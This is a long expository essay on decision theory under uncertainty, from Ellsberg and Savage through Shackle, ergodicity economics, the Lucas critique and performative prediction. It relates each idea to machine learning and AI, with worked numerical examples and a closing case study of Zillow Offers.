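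Ellsberg answered in his doctoral thesis that the coin either changes the problem or fails to make the axioms more compelling. He had a point. An urn with few black balls is bad for bet II and good for bet III, so combining the bets removes the ambiguity that made each unattractive. Raiffa's argument works only against someone who already accepts that a mixture of two bets can't be better than both of them.

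It is also unclear how many people choose this way. Many experiments have found the pattern, but Binmore reports that he and two colleagues found very little of it in 2012, as did other researchers in 2013 and 2014. The results seem to depend mainly on whether participants suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. Someone who expects him to remove whichever colour she bets on need not be breaking the axioms, because her bet then affects the chance of black.

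Savage's theory can also represent ignorance of the urn, though in a different way. Suppose someone thinks that every mix of black and yellow is equally likely. She gives black a probability of one third, just as she would if she knew that there were 30 of each. But if she sees a black ball drawn and put back, she will raise the chance that the next non-red ball is black from one half to about two thirds. Someone who knew that the mix was even would keep it at one half. Her ignorance affects how fast she learns, and so how much she should pay for a trial draw, but not how she bets if she gets only one chance.

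Ellsberg's subjects let ignorance affect the single bet too, as Knight expected. Letting it affect the bet and leaving it out both seem defensible, and a programmer could build either policy into a machine. The urn example supports Knight's claim that confidence matters separately from the estimate, but it gives no reason to think that machines must handle confidence badly.

### Small worlds

Everyone who bets on Ellsberg's urn knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Someone launching a new kind of drink may get a result they had not considered, as if they had drawn a green ball. Savage had noticed this kind of difficulty before Ellsberg wrote.

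Savage contrasted two approaches to decisions with the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, so a person lists every state of the world and chooses a plan that covers all of them. Taken to the extreme, this would mean planning one's whole life now in every detail, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He thought that people could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way, but that they could apply the theory to a *small world*, an artificially simple problem in which looking ahead is possible. His son gives much the same account in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

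Savage's theory can handle some gaps in a person's knowledge. If the man with the eggs doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, he can replace his two states with four, to cover both answers. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the list, so 30 questions produce more than a billion states. A faster computer could help process a list that long, but a person still has to think of the questions. Savage could offer no rule for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice was "a matter of judgment and experience". Applying his theory therefore requires something like Knight's judgment.

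This matters more for novelty than the urn does. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, divides the probability of two events happening together by the probability of the one that has been observed:

P(E | F) = P(E and F) / P(F)

Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of F, which is impossible if F was never on the list or was given a probability of zero. On Binmore's reading of Savage, a person should first ask what she would believe after every possible course of events, and adjust her answers until they are consistent. Bayes' rule then only saves her from having to remember all those answers. An event she never considered was not part of that exercise, so it may give her good reason to rethink all her probabilities. Binmore adds that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light cannot simply be added together.

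Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, apply the distinction to advice from AI. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches and follows an AI tool's advice to go left. The tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. Better estimates of walking time would not have helped, because the tool's small world left out shelter.

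In theory, a missing outcome is a different problem from the usual kinds of distribution shift, which change only the probabilities. But the story is invented, and a human guide could have forgotten about shelter too. Also, not all machines work from a short fixed list. A language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of words, so it might well have mentioned shelter if the hiker had told it about the storm.

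### When a new outcome turns up

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe how beliefs should change when the list of states turns out to be incomplete. They define a state by the consequence each available action would have. Two actions with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the original states in two, giving 2³ = 8.

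One of their examples of a new consequence is Columbus, who could have foreseen sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding an unknown continent. People can also know about an action and a consequence separately, then discover that one leads to the other. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water.

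Suppose the shop owner gives her new drink a 0.5 chance of flopping, a 0.3 chance of selling modestly and a 0.2 chance of being a hit. She then learns that the government might ban its sweetener, which had never occurred to her. If she gives a ban a probability of 0.2, she should multiply the old probabilities by 0.8, which makes them 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. A flop is still two and a half times as likely as a hit. In general, for any two old states s and t, with π for the old probabilities and π* for the new,

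π*(s) / π*(t) = π(s) / π(t)

When the discovery is a new action, the same holds for the groups of states that s and t have split into. The name reflects the rule's resemblance to Bayes' rule in reverse. Bayes' rule removes states and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so if the owner later learned that a ban was impossible, her probabilities would return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Karni and Vierø derive the result from axioms like Savage's. They mainly add the assumptions that a discovery doesn't change how people rank gambles with known odds or how they rank two actions that differ only in the old states.

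The rule does not supply the probability of the ban, and the owner's decision may depend on it. Suppose a flop would lose her $100,000, modest sales would earn $50,000 and a hit $400,000. Before she thought of the ban, her expected profit was $45,000. If a ban would cost her $300,000 and has probability δ, her expected profit in thousands of dollars is

45(1 − δ) − 300δ

This is positive only if δ is below about 13%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap and reply that Bayes' rule doesn't supply the probabilities it starts from either. That is fair, but it means the owner must still judge the new danger herself.

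Keeping the old ratios may also be wrong if the discovery is evidence about the old outcomes. The owner might learn of the possible ban because similar drinks abroad have become popular enough to worry regulators. She should then think a hit more likely relative to a flop. She could first add the ban and then update on the news from abroad, but the rule would cover only the first step.

Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. These people assign a probability to making such a discovery and a utility to consequences they cannot describe. This could explain why a cautious owner keeps money in reserve without a particular risk in mind. But both numbers are inferred from her own choices, so they reflect her caution and may poorly predict how many surprises she will face.

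### A prior over all computable hypotheses

In the early 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff tried to make a list from which no hypothesis that a computer could work out would be missing. His method writes everything observed so far as a string x of 0s and 1s, and considers every program for some general-purpose computer. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves its weight. The weight of the string is the sum over all programs whose output begins with it:

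M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where x1 is the string with a 1 added and x0 the string with a 0 added. After 01010101, a program that repeats "01" for ever counts for a lot because it is short. A program that prints the same eight digits and then does something else is usually longer, and one that is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. But it does count for something. If the pattern breaks, programs that allowed for the break are already on the list, and Bayes' rule can raise their share.

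Solomonoff also proved a limit on the total error of his predictions. Suppose that a computable process, which may or may not involve chance, produces the digits. The squared differences between his probability and the true one at each step have a finite expected total, even if the digits go on for ever. This total is at most roughly 0.35 for each bit in the shortest description of the process, or about 350 for a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

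A total of 350 is tiny over a million predictions, but it offers no protection for a single factory, because the squared gap on one prediction can never exceed 1. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Enough data will outweigh that choice, but when there is hardly any data, the language may determine the answer.

No computer can carry out the whole calculation either, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce a given output. A practical version has to leave some programs out, and someone has to decide which. Even the full version would only predict what the shop owner will observe, so she would still have to work out how bad it would be to lose her house.

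## 1949 to 1983: decisions that cannot be repeated

A shop owner who mortgages her house to launch a drink cannot launch it a hundred times and keep the average result. The English economist George Shackle thought this made frequencies useless to her, even if someone could measure them. Earl and Littleboy (2014) recount in *Potential Surprise and Choice* that his 1949 book, *Expectation in Economics*, made him a star for a time. In that book, he rejected weighting outcomes by probability and adding up scores for outcomes when only one of them can happen.

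### Crucial decisions

An insurer of 100,000 houses can rely on the frequency of fires because it adds all the fires and premiums together. Derbyshire explains, in slides on scenario planning, that Shackle distinguished trials that belong to such a series from trials that do not. A *crucial* decision permanently changes the circumstances in which it was made, so no series can form. In Shackle's example, Napoleon could not fight Waterloo a hundred times and count on the Prussians sometimes arriving too late. If the shop owner's drink fails, she has no house left to mortgage for another try. If it succeeds, rivals will copy it, and her next drink will enter a different market.

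A decision that can't be repeated can still have similar cases. A patient can't repeat an operation that kills him, but he would still much prefer one that kills 2% of patients to one that kills 20%. Other patients supply the reference class, even though he will get a single result and not their average. Shackle's argument is stronger when a decision changes the circumstances for everyone, as opening the first supermarket in a town does, because the second opens in a town that already has one. Even then, first supermarkets in other towns may be similar enough to be worth counting.

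### Potential surprise

Shackle replaced probability with *potential surprise*, which is how surprised a person thinks she would be if an outcome happened. It is zero for anything she finds perfectly possible and rises to a maximum for anything she thinks impossible. The shop owner might fill in a table like this, with 1 as the maximum:

| Outcome | Profit | Potential surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Flop | −$100,000 | 0 |
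| Modest sales | $50,000 | 0 |
| Hit | $400,000 | 0.4 |
| Government bans the sweetener | −$300,000 | 0.3 |

Unlike probabilities, surprise values don't have to add up to a fixed total. When she first thinks of the ban, she can enter it at 0.3 without changing the other rows, which suits someone who expects her list to be incomplete.

In Shackle's theory she then concentrates on the one gain and the one loss that most hold her attention. An outcome holds more attention the larger the amount and the less it would surprise her, but the strength of each effect depends on her. Suppose attention equals the amount multiplied by one minus the surprise. In thousands, the gains score 240 for the hit and 50 for modest sales, and the losses score 210 for the ban and 100 for the flop. She would weigh the hit against the ban and disregard the rest.

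This discards information that she probably should use. Suppose another drink has the same four outcomes plus nine more ways to lose $100,000, none of them surprising. Shackle's method rates the two drinks equally. The surprise values are also her own judgments, so they can be as wrong as Savage's subjective probabilities. A computer could store and apply them just as easily, so the theory supports human judgment only if people are better than computers at imagining what might happen.

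Most economists lost interest in the theory. Kenneth Arrow thought this was because they lacked the mathematical tools for it, and doubted that people thought Shackle was wrong. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* reports that in the 1980s planners at Royal Dutch Shell saw that the theory resembled their own method of writing several stories about the future without giving them probabilities. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, draws on Shackle to study decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can fully model.

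### Davidson's non-ergodic economy

Paul Davidson, an American economist and leading post-Keynesian, gave the argument a more mathematical form. The post-Keynesians put uncertainty at the centre of Keynes's work. Davidson's *Rational Expectations* (1982) attacked the theory that people's forecasts are right on average. Its subtitle calls the theory a fallacious foundation for studying "crucial decision-making processes". He objected that the economy is not *ergodic*.

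A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity x,

lim (1/T) Σₜ xₜ = E[x]

where the left side follows one history for T steps, with T growing without limit, and the right side averages over all the histories that might have happened. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

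In an ergodic economy, people could learn the odds of what comes next from a long enough record. Davidson held that no such record exists for important decisions, because people's actions today help to create the future. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, quotes his description of an economy moving "from an irrevocable past to an uncertain, not statistically predictable future". But in *A rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique of the ergodic/nonergodic explanation* (2015), Davidson wrote that Keynes's theory does not assume that all economic activity is non-ergodic.

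If he was right, any person or machine that learns only from past data has a serious problem. But he infers that nobody can know the probabilities of a process if it is not ergodic, and a simple urn is a counterexample.

### Pólya's urn

An urn named after the mathematician George Pólya starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. The process is not ergodic, because the average over all histories is 50%, while one history might settle at 83% and another at 12%.

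Yet anyone can calculate every probability. If seven of the first eight draws are red, the urn holds eight red balls and two black, so the next draw has an 80% chance of being red, and the expected long-run share of red is also 80%. Davies (2002), in *Two Cheers for This Year's Nobel Prize*, defended Davidson by arguing that speaking of "expectations" of a non-ergodic system is meaningless, and that positive feedback usually makes a system non-ergodic. Pólya's urn has positive feedback, since each red draw makes further red draws more likely, but its expectations can be calculated exactly.

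Past draws are also a good guide to the future of the same urn. Suppose that 79 of the first 98 draws are red, so the urn now holds 80 red balls and 20 black. The long-run share of red will be about 80%, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. Someone who sees only one history can learn little about the average over all histories, but doesn't need that average to bet on this urn.

She does not even need to know the rule. The draws have the same probabilities as tosses of a bent coin whose chance of heads was picked at random beforehand. A learner who wrongly believes she is watching such a coin, and who starts by treating every bias as equally likely, will also put the chance of red on the next draw at 80% after seven reds in eight draws. Her forecasts will be as good as those of someone who knows about the extra balls.

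So no amount of data from one urn can show which of the two processes produced it. The economist Rod O'Donnell made a more general version of this objection to Davidson, asking how anyone could know that an economy was non-ergodic when the definition concerns an infinite history and people have only a short one. He thought Keynes had instead given up the assumption that people have perfect knowledge. Davidson replied that by this standard astronomers could not know they were able to predict eclipses, which they do to the minute. But astronomers calculate eclipses from laws of motion, so, like someone who knows how the urn works, they don't have to wait for long-run averages.

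Ergodic processes can also be hard to predict. Álvarez and Ehnts, in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, point to chaotic systems, in which a tiny error in measuring the present grows until forecasts are useless. Some of these systems are ergodic, so their long-run averages are reliable, but those averages are little help in predicting what will happen next month.

The critics mostly accept that the economic future is uncertain but object to Davidson's explanation of why. Rosser (2015) examined the dispute in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*. According to Olesen, Rosser thinks Keynes was probably more worried about whether data from different times are alike. Keynes wrote in 1938 that the material of economics is "in too many respects, not homogeneous through time". Olesen is more sympathetic to Davidson. He finds Davidson's approach flawed but accepts his picture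 of an open, changeable economy. This picture seems reasonable, but the changes it describes are concept shift, so it gives no separate reason for learned rules to fail.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make an inference about AI much like Davidson's. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, that the data a model receives in use must therefore differ in distribution from its training data, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible. The inference from non-ergodicity to distribution shift fails for Pólya's urn, which is non-ergodic but has no such shift. Before anyone draws a ball, the first draw and the thousandth both have a 50% chance of being red, and any ten draws in a row have the same joint distribution as any other ten. Conversely, an economy that switches at random between booms and slumps of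 about twenty years each is ergodic, but a rule fitted during a boom will be applied to different data in the slump.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that complex systems have no stable set of possible states, which would cause distribution shift regardless of ergodicity. How much a model's performance then drops depends on how much of what it learned still holds, which their mathematics does not determine.

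### A gamble that grows on average

Ergodicity has a more practical use in deciding what to maximise. Suppose a player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three players out of four have lost money.

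A typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). After 100 rounds the median player has 52 cents, while average wealth is about $13,150 and keeps rising because a few players make enormous fortunes. Only about 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, and only about 1 in 7,000 are ahead after 1,000.

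The physicist Ole Peters argues in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) that economists have overlooked this difference, and that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity without saying so. An average over all outcomes, he argues, is what a person would get if she could share her winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes. He thinks she should instead maximise the growth rate of her own wealth over time. When wealth multiplies, this means maximising the average of its logarithm. Staking everything on the gamble lowers that average by about 0.05 a round, so she should refuse to do so, but she can gain by staking less. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth on each toss, it typically grows by about 0.6% a round.

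Economists replied that nobody has to live through an average for it to be a sensible way of ranking choices. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility theory covers single decisions and assumes nothing about what happens over time. They also give a case in which maximising growth is absurd. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes lasting three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with a probability of 0.9999, and otherwise all but wipes it out, dividing it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. In powers of ten, A grows by −3 a round and B by

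0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19

so A has the higher growth rate. But B gives her a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million.

Someone who played B for ever would certainly be ruined, so the growth rate is a fair guide to a very long series of bets. It is a poor guide to three rounds, and there is even less reason to use it for a single unrepeatable decision, the kind that concerned Shackle.

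Part of the dispute is about who deserves the credit. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, and Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that in a standard investment problem Peters's advice is the same as Bernoulli's. An investor should put a fraction

(μ − r) / (γσ²)

of her wealth into shares, where μ − r is how much more they return than a safe asset, σ is their volatility and γ is her aversion to risk. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. If shares return 4 percentage points more and have a volatility of 20%, maximising growth puts everything into shares, whereas someone with γ = 2 would put in half. Toda complains that the new theory has produced few predictions that anyone could test. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, similarly regard it as an old method with a new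 justification. Eleven authors replied that laboratory experiments support the theory, and Ford and Kay were not persuaded.

In the experiment that Peters cites, researchers in Copenhagen gave participants about $150 in each of two settings. Participants made 312 choices between bets of fixed dollar amounts in the first setting, and 312 between bets of fixed shares of their wealth in the second. They were more cautious in the second, as Peters would expect. But Doctor and colleagues note that only ten choices in each setting counted, picked at random afterwards, and that people find compound growth hard to work out. The participants may have been avoiding ambiguity, like Ellsberg's subjects, rather than maximising growth.

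Peters is right that maximizing expected dollars is a bad goal for someone whose gains and losses compound. But this has little to do with Knightian uncertainty, because everyone knows the coin is fair. The player faces pure risk, and her difficulty is working out what the outcomes are worth to her.

Machines can have the same difficulty. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a common algorithm for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The program could choose what share of its wealth to stake on the coin. It did better than a program that always staked everything, but it still lost money over time. A designer can correct this fault by changing what the program maximises. *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes adding the growth rate to that target, estimated from the rewards the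 program has seen.

Baumann and colleagues also imagine a delivery robot. It earns 90 points on a short route through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys it, and 80 points on a safe route. For a single trip, the short route is better on average, at 89 points against 80. But over 1,000 trips, a robot that always takes the short route earns only about 8,900 points on average, because it will probably be destroyed early, while the safe route earns 80,000. An ordinary expected value gives the right answer here if the designer counts the deliveries a destroyed robot will never make.

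### Mistakes that end the game

The robot's designer knows that the crowd is dangerous. A learner that doesn't know this may have to find out by going there, and most learning guarantees don't cover whether it will survive.

Those guarantees can be general in other ways. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, studied learning without assuming that the data are ergodic or that past and future cases come from one distribution. In one version, a learner repeatedly sees an input, predicts the outcome and then finds out the right answer. The inputs can follow almost any process, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. For the average error to fall to zero whatever that relation is, new kinds of input must become rare. However someone sorts the inputs into kinds, the number of kinds seen by day n must grow more slowly than n. This condition holds for Pólya's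 urn, which has only two kinds of ball, but fails for a shop where one day in ten is always unlike any day before it. If a single error can be arbitrarily large, new kinds of input must eventually stop appearing.

A learner's average error can fall to zero even if it makes some errors, and one of those could be fatal. For example, a machine might have two identical-looking buttons, one that pays $1 per press and one that costs $1. A learner can try both and then stay with the one that pays. It wastes at most one press, which leaves it $2 short, so over 1,000 presses its average shortfall is at most a fifth of a cent per press.

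Now suppose that the bad button ends the game for good. Let q be the probability that the learner presses the left button first. If the left button is bad, the learner fails with probability q, and if the right button is bad, it fails with probability 1 − q. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no learner can guarantee a better than even chance of surviving its first press, however much computing power it has. With ten such machines in a row, the best chance of survival it can guarantee is 1 in 1,024. The learner can avoid the risk by refusing to press, but then it earns nothing.

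This problem differs from distribution shift because nothing about the buttons changes. The data that would identify the bad button exist only after someone has pressed it. Learning by trial therefore fails in principle here, for people as much as for models. Information from elsewhere helps, such as a warning label or a report from someone who used a similar machine. A model trained on other people's records may have more of this information than a person does.

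### Asking for help

The information could also come from a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a learner that faces a series of situations and can either act or ask what the mentor would do. Each action has some chance μₜ of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner never sees these chances. Its probability of surviving all T steps is their product:

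μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small dangers add up. An action that is 99.9% safe each time leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 repetitions. The aim is to survive almost as often as the mentor would, while asking the mentor for help less and less often.

The learner has to apply the mentor's advice to situations it didn't ask about, so Plaut and colleagues assume that an action that is right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, they assume the extra danger is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

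They prove that this is not enough by itself. In the worst case, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many small groups, where the right answer for one group gives no clue to the right answer for any other. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 groups, a million decisions and 1,000 questions. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 groups and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of getting through all of them without one is less than 1 in 50,000.

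The result is much better if the mentor follows a policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weight for each policy in the family and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and whenever it is about to take an action the mentor has not recommended in a similar situation. As the number of decisions grows, both its total extra chance of catastrophe and the share of decisions on which it asks go to zero. In such settings, learning to avoid irreversible mistakes with a mentor's help is no harder than learning to avoid reversible ones.

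The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If one number describes each situation, the limit on the extra danger shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of decisions, so halving the limit takes eight times as many decisions. With ten numbers, it shrinks like T^(−1/21), and halving it takes about two million times as many. These are worst-case limits, and a learner may do much better in practice.

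The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor's performance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no reliable mentor exists for it. The shop owner could ask someone who has launched drinks in other countries, if those markets are similar enough to hers. If nobody has launched anything like her drink, a mentor would have to guess too, and she would have no record of how well that person guesses.

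## 1976: the Lucas critique and rules that change what they predict

Even a long record of similar cases can mislead a decision maker if the decision changes how people behave. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to the statistical models governments used to choose economic policy. He thought little in his essay was new and traced its point of view to Knight.

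The models included the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. In simulations with these models, a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

### A trade-off that disappears

Suppose that unemployment u is 6% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

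u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. For twenty years inflation has varied around 2%, and everyone has expected 2%. A planner who plots the records finds the line

u = 7 − 0.5π

and it fits perfectly. She concludes that raising inflation from 2% to 6% will cut unemployment by 2 points, from 6% to 4%. This may work for a year. But once workers and firms expect 6%, they allow for it in wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6%.

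A longer record of the same kind would not have helped her, because expected inflation was 2% throughout and she could not have separated the effect of inflation from the effect of unexpected inflation. Refitting the line afterwards would not help either. The new line, u = 9 − 0.5π, predicts 4% unemployment at 10% inflation, and she would make the same mistake again if she relied on it.

The half point is not a constant of nature either. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising. She should produce more only if her own price has risen relative to the others. The share of a surprise that she puts down to her own product is

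τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of her price relative to other prices, and σ is that of the general price level around what people expected. If both are 2%, she puts half of the surprise down to her own product. If erratic policy raises σ to 4%, she puts down only a fifth, and the half point of unemployment shrinks to a fifth of a point. A planner who relies on surprises therefore weakens them.

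The old data can also make a policy look too weak. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit would increase investment in equipment, assuming firms would regard it as permanent. A government fighting a slump wants firms to regard it as temporary, so that they hurry to buy. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, with an average of five years between credits, could have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected a more realistic delay to reduce the figure somewhat.

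Lucas admired the models' short-term forecasts, which forecasters kept accurate by correcting for recent errors, but he denied that this accuracy was evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, a learned decision rule's accuracy on past cases that developers held back from training is not evidence about what using the rule will do, because those cases date from before anyone used it.

Keynesian economists questioned how much the problem mattered in practice and generally attributed the high unemployment and inflation of the 1970s to other causes. Lucas's logic shows that behaviour can change with policy, but the size of the change has to be estimated from evidence.

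### Data that depend on the rule

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a general form. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use a decision rule θ. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The expected loss of a rule is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

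where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on case z. The rule matters twice, because it determines both the predictions and the cases that test them.

A rule is *stable* if no other rule would do better on the data it produces. Formally, θ* is stable if choosing θ = θ* minimises

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining on those data would give the same rule again.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

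ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the rule changes by one unit, and β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the rule changes. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best rule. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ.

With squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. Suppose a bank's default rate is 4% plus half the rate it predicts. If it predicts 4%, the actual rate is 6%. It then predicts 6% and gets 7%, predicts 7% and gets 7.5%, and eventually settles at 8%. At that point its forecast is correct on average, even though its own interest rates cause half of the defaults.

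If people respond too strongly, there may be no stable rule. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. Forecasting a jam then keeps the bridge clear, while forecasting a clear bridge causes a jam. An app that retrains every day will switch between the two forecasts forever.

A stable rule can also be the worst one available. Suppose the shop owner gives θ metres of shelf to mangoes and earns a weekly profit of 10(zθ − θ²/2) dollars, where z measures customers' interest in mangoes. For any fixed z, the best shelf length is z metres. But customers notice mangoes more when she displays more of them, so z is 0.75θ. She starts with 4 metres, the most her shop can hold.

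| Round | Shelf | Customer interest | Profit | Best shelf if interest stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | 3 | $40 | 3 m |
| 2 | 3 m | 2.25 | $22.50 | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 2.25 m | 1.69 | $12.66 | 1.69 m |
| Eventually | 0 m | 0 | $0 | 0 m |

Each change would be an improvement if interest stayed the same, but together they take her from the highest profit to the lowest. Here γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence condition holds. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which retraining converges to the worst rule whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

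Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable rules and the best rule are close together when people respond only weakly. They are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the mango example this bound is 6 metres, but the shop has only 4, so the bound doesn't exclude any of the possible rules.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any algorithm whose average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks to zero as it learns. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews many other ways of reaching stability, some of which train against a set of possible distributions. But the shop owner's problem is that she reached a stable rule. She would do better to try each shelf length for a week and compare the profits. She would risk little, since she can always move the mangoes back.

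Her experiment works only if customers respond to 3 metres of mangoes the same way each time. Perdomo and colleagues make a similar assumption, that using the same rule twice produces the same distribution. The assumption fails if a rival copies her display, or if customers respond to what they expect her to do next, as in Lucas's examples.

### Trading signals after publication

Finance offers some of the best evidence on how people respond to a known pattern, because researchers publish the patterns and anyone can trade on them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 signals from 80 studies that had used them to predict which shares would do better than others. For most signals, they simulated buying the fifth of shares ranked highest and betting against the fifth ranked lowest.

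In the period that the original researchers studied, the average signal earned 0.582% a month. The return was 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The data end in 2013, an average of 13 years after a signal's publication.

Luck can explain the first decline, because researchers who look at many patterns will publish some that did well partly by chance and then do worse. But some traders may also have heard about a signal before it was published, so luck explains at most the 26%. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications. They found larger declines for signals that had earned more and for signals in shares that were cheap to trade. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication.

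In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns during the same periods as about 200 published signals. After those periods ended, the ratios it found kept 51% of their original returns and the published signals kept 53%. Since patterns found without any theory faded about as much as the published ones, publication may not be the main cause of the fading.

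The comparison does not rule out publication as a cause of the decline. Many of the ratios resemble published signals, so traders who read about a signal could have eroded the returns on similar ratios. McLean and Pontiff also compared the same signals before and after publication, which is a more direct test. Publication probably reduced returns, but it is hard to say how much they would have fallen anyway as traders found the patterns themselves.

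Some patterns lasted a long time. The kinds of ratio that worked best from 1963 to 1980 had returns that were, on average, no lower from 1981 to 2004. After 2004 their returns were only about 40% of the original level. Other researchers have linked this fall to the internet and to traders learning from academic work. A rule fitted to the early data would have worked well for 24 years before it weakened.

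A trader who tests a signal on old prices finds out what it would have earned before others used it. Suppose it earned 0.6% a month, and each fund that trades on it lowers the return by 0.05 percentage points. One fund would earn 0.55%, but twelve funds would earn nothing, even though all twelve saw the same test results. When funds use similar models, strategies that used to be separate can also start to move together. McLean and Pontiff found that after publication, a signal's returns moved more closely with those of other published signals and less closely with those of unpublished ones. Someone who spreads her money over twenty published signals may therefore have less protection than she would expect from the old data.

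### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business used automated valuations to make quick cash offers, then repaired and resold the homes. In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

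Zillow's managers told investors on a call that they had to forecast prices three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Instead, they made 5.76% on homes in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Their forecasts had lagged behind when prices rose rapidly, then overshot when the rise slowed. This is ordinary forecast error in a changing market, and it could have happened even if no seller had reacted to Zillow.

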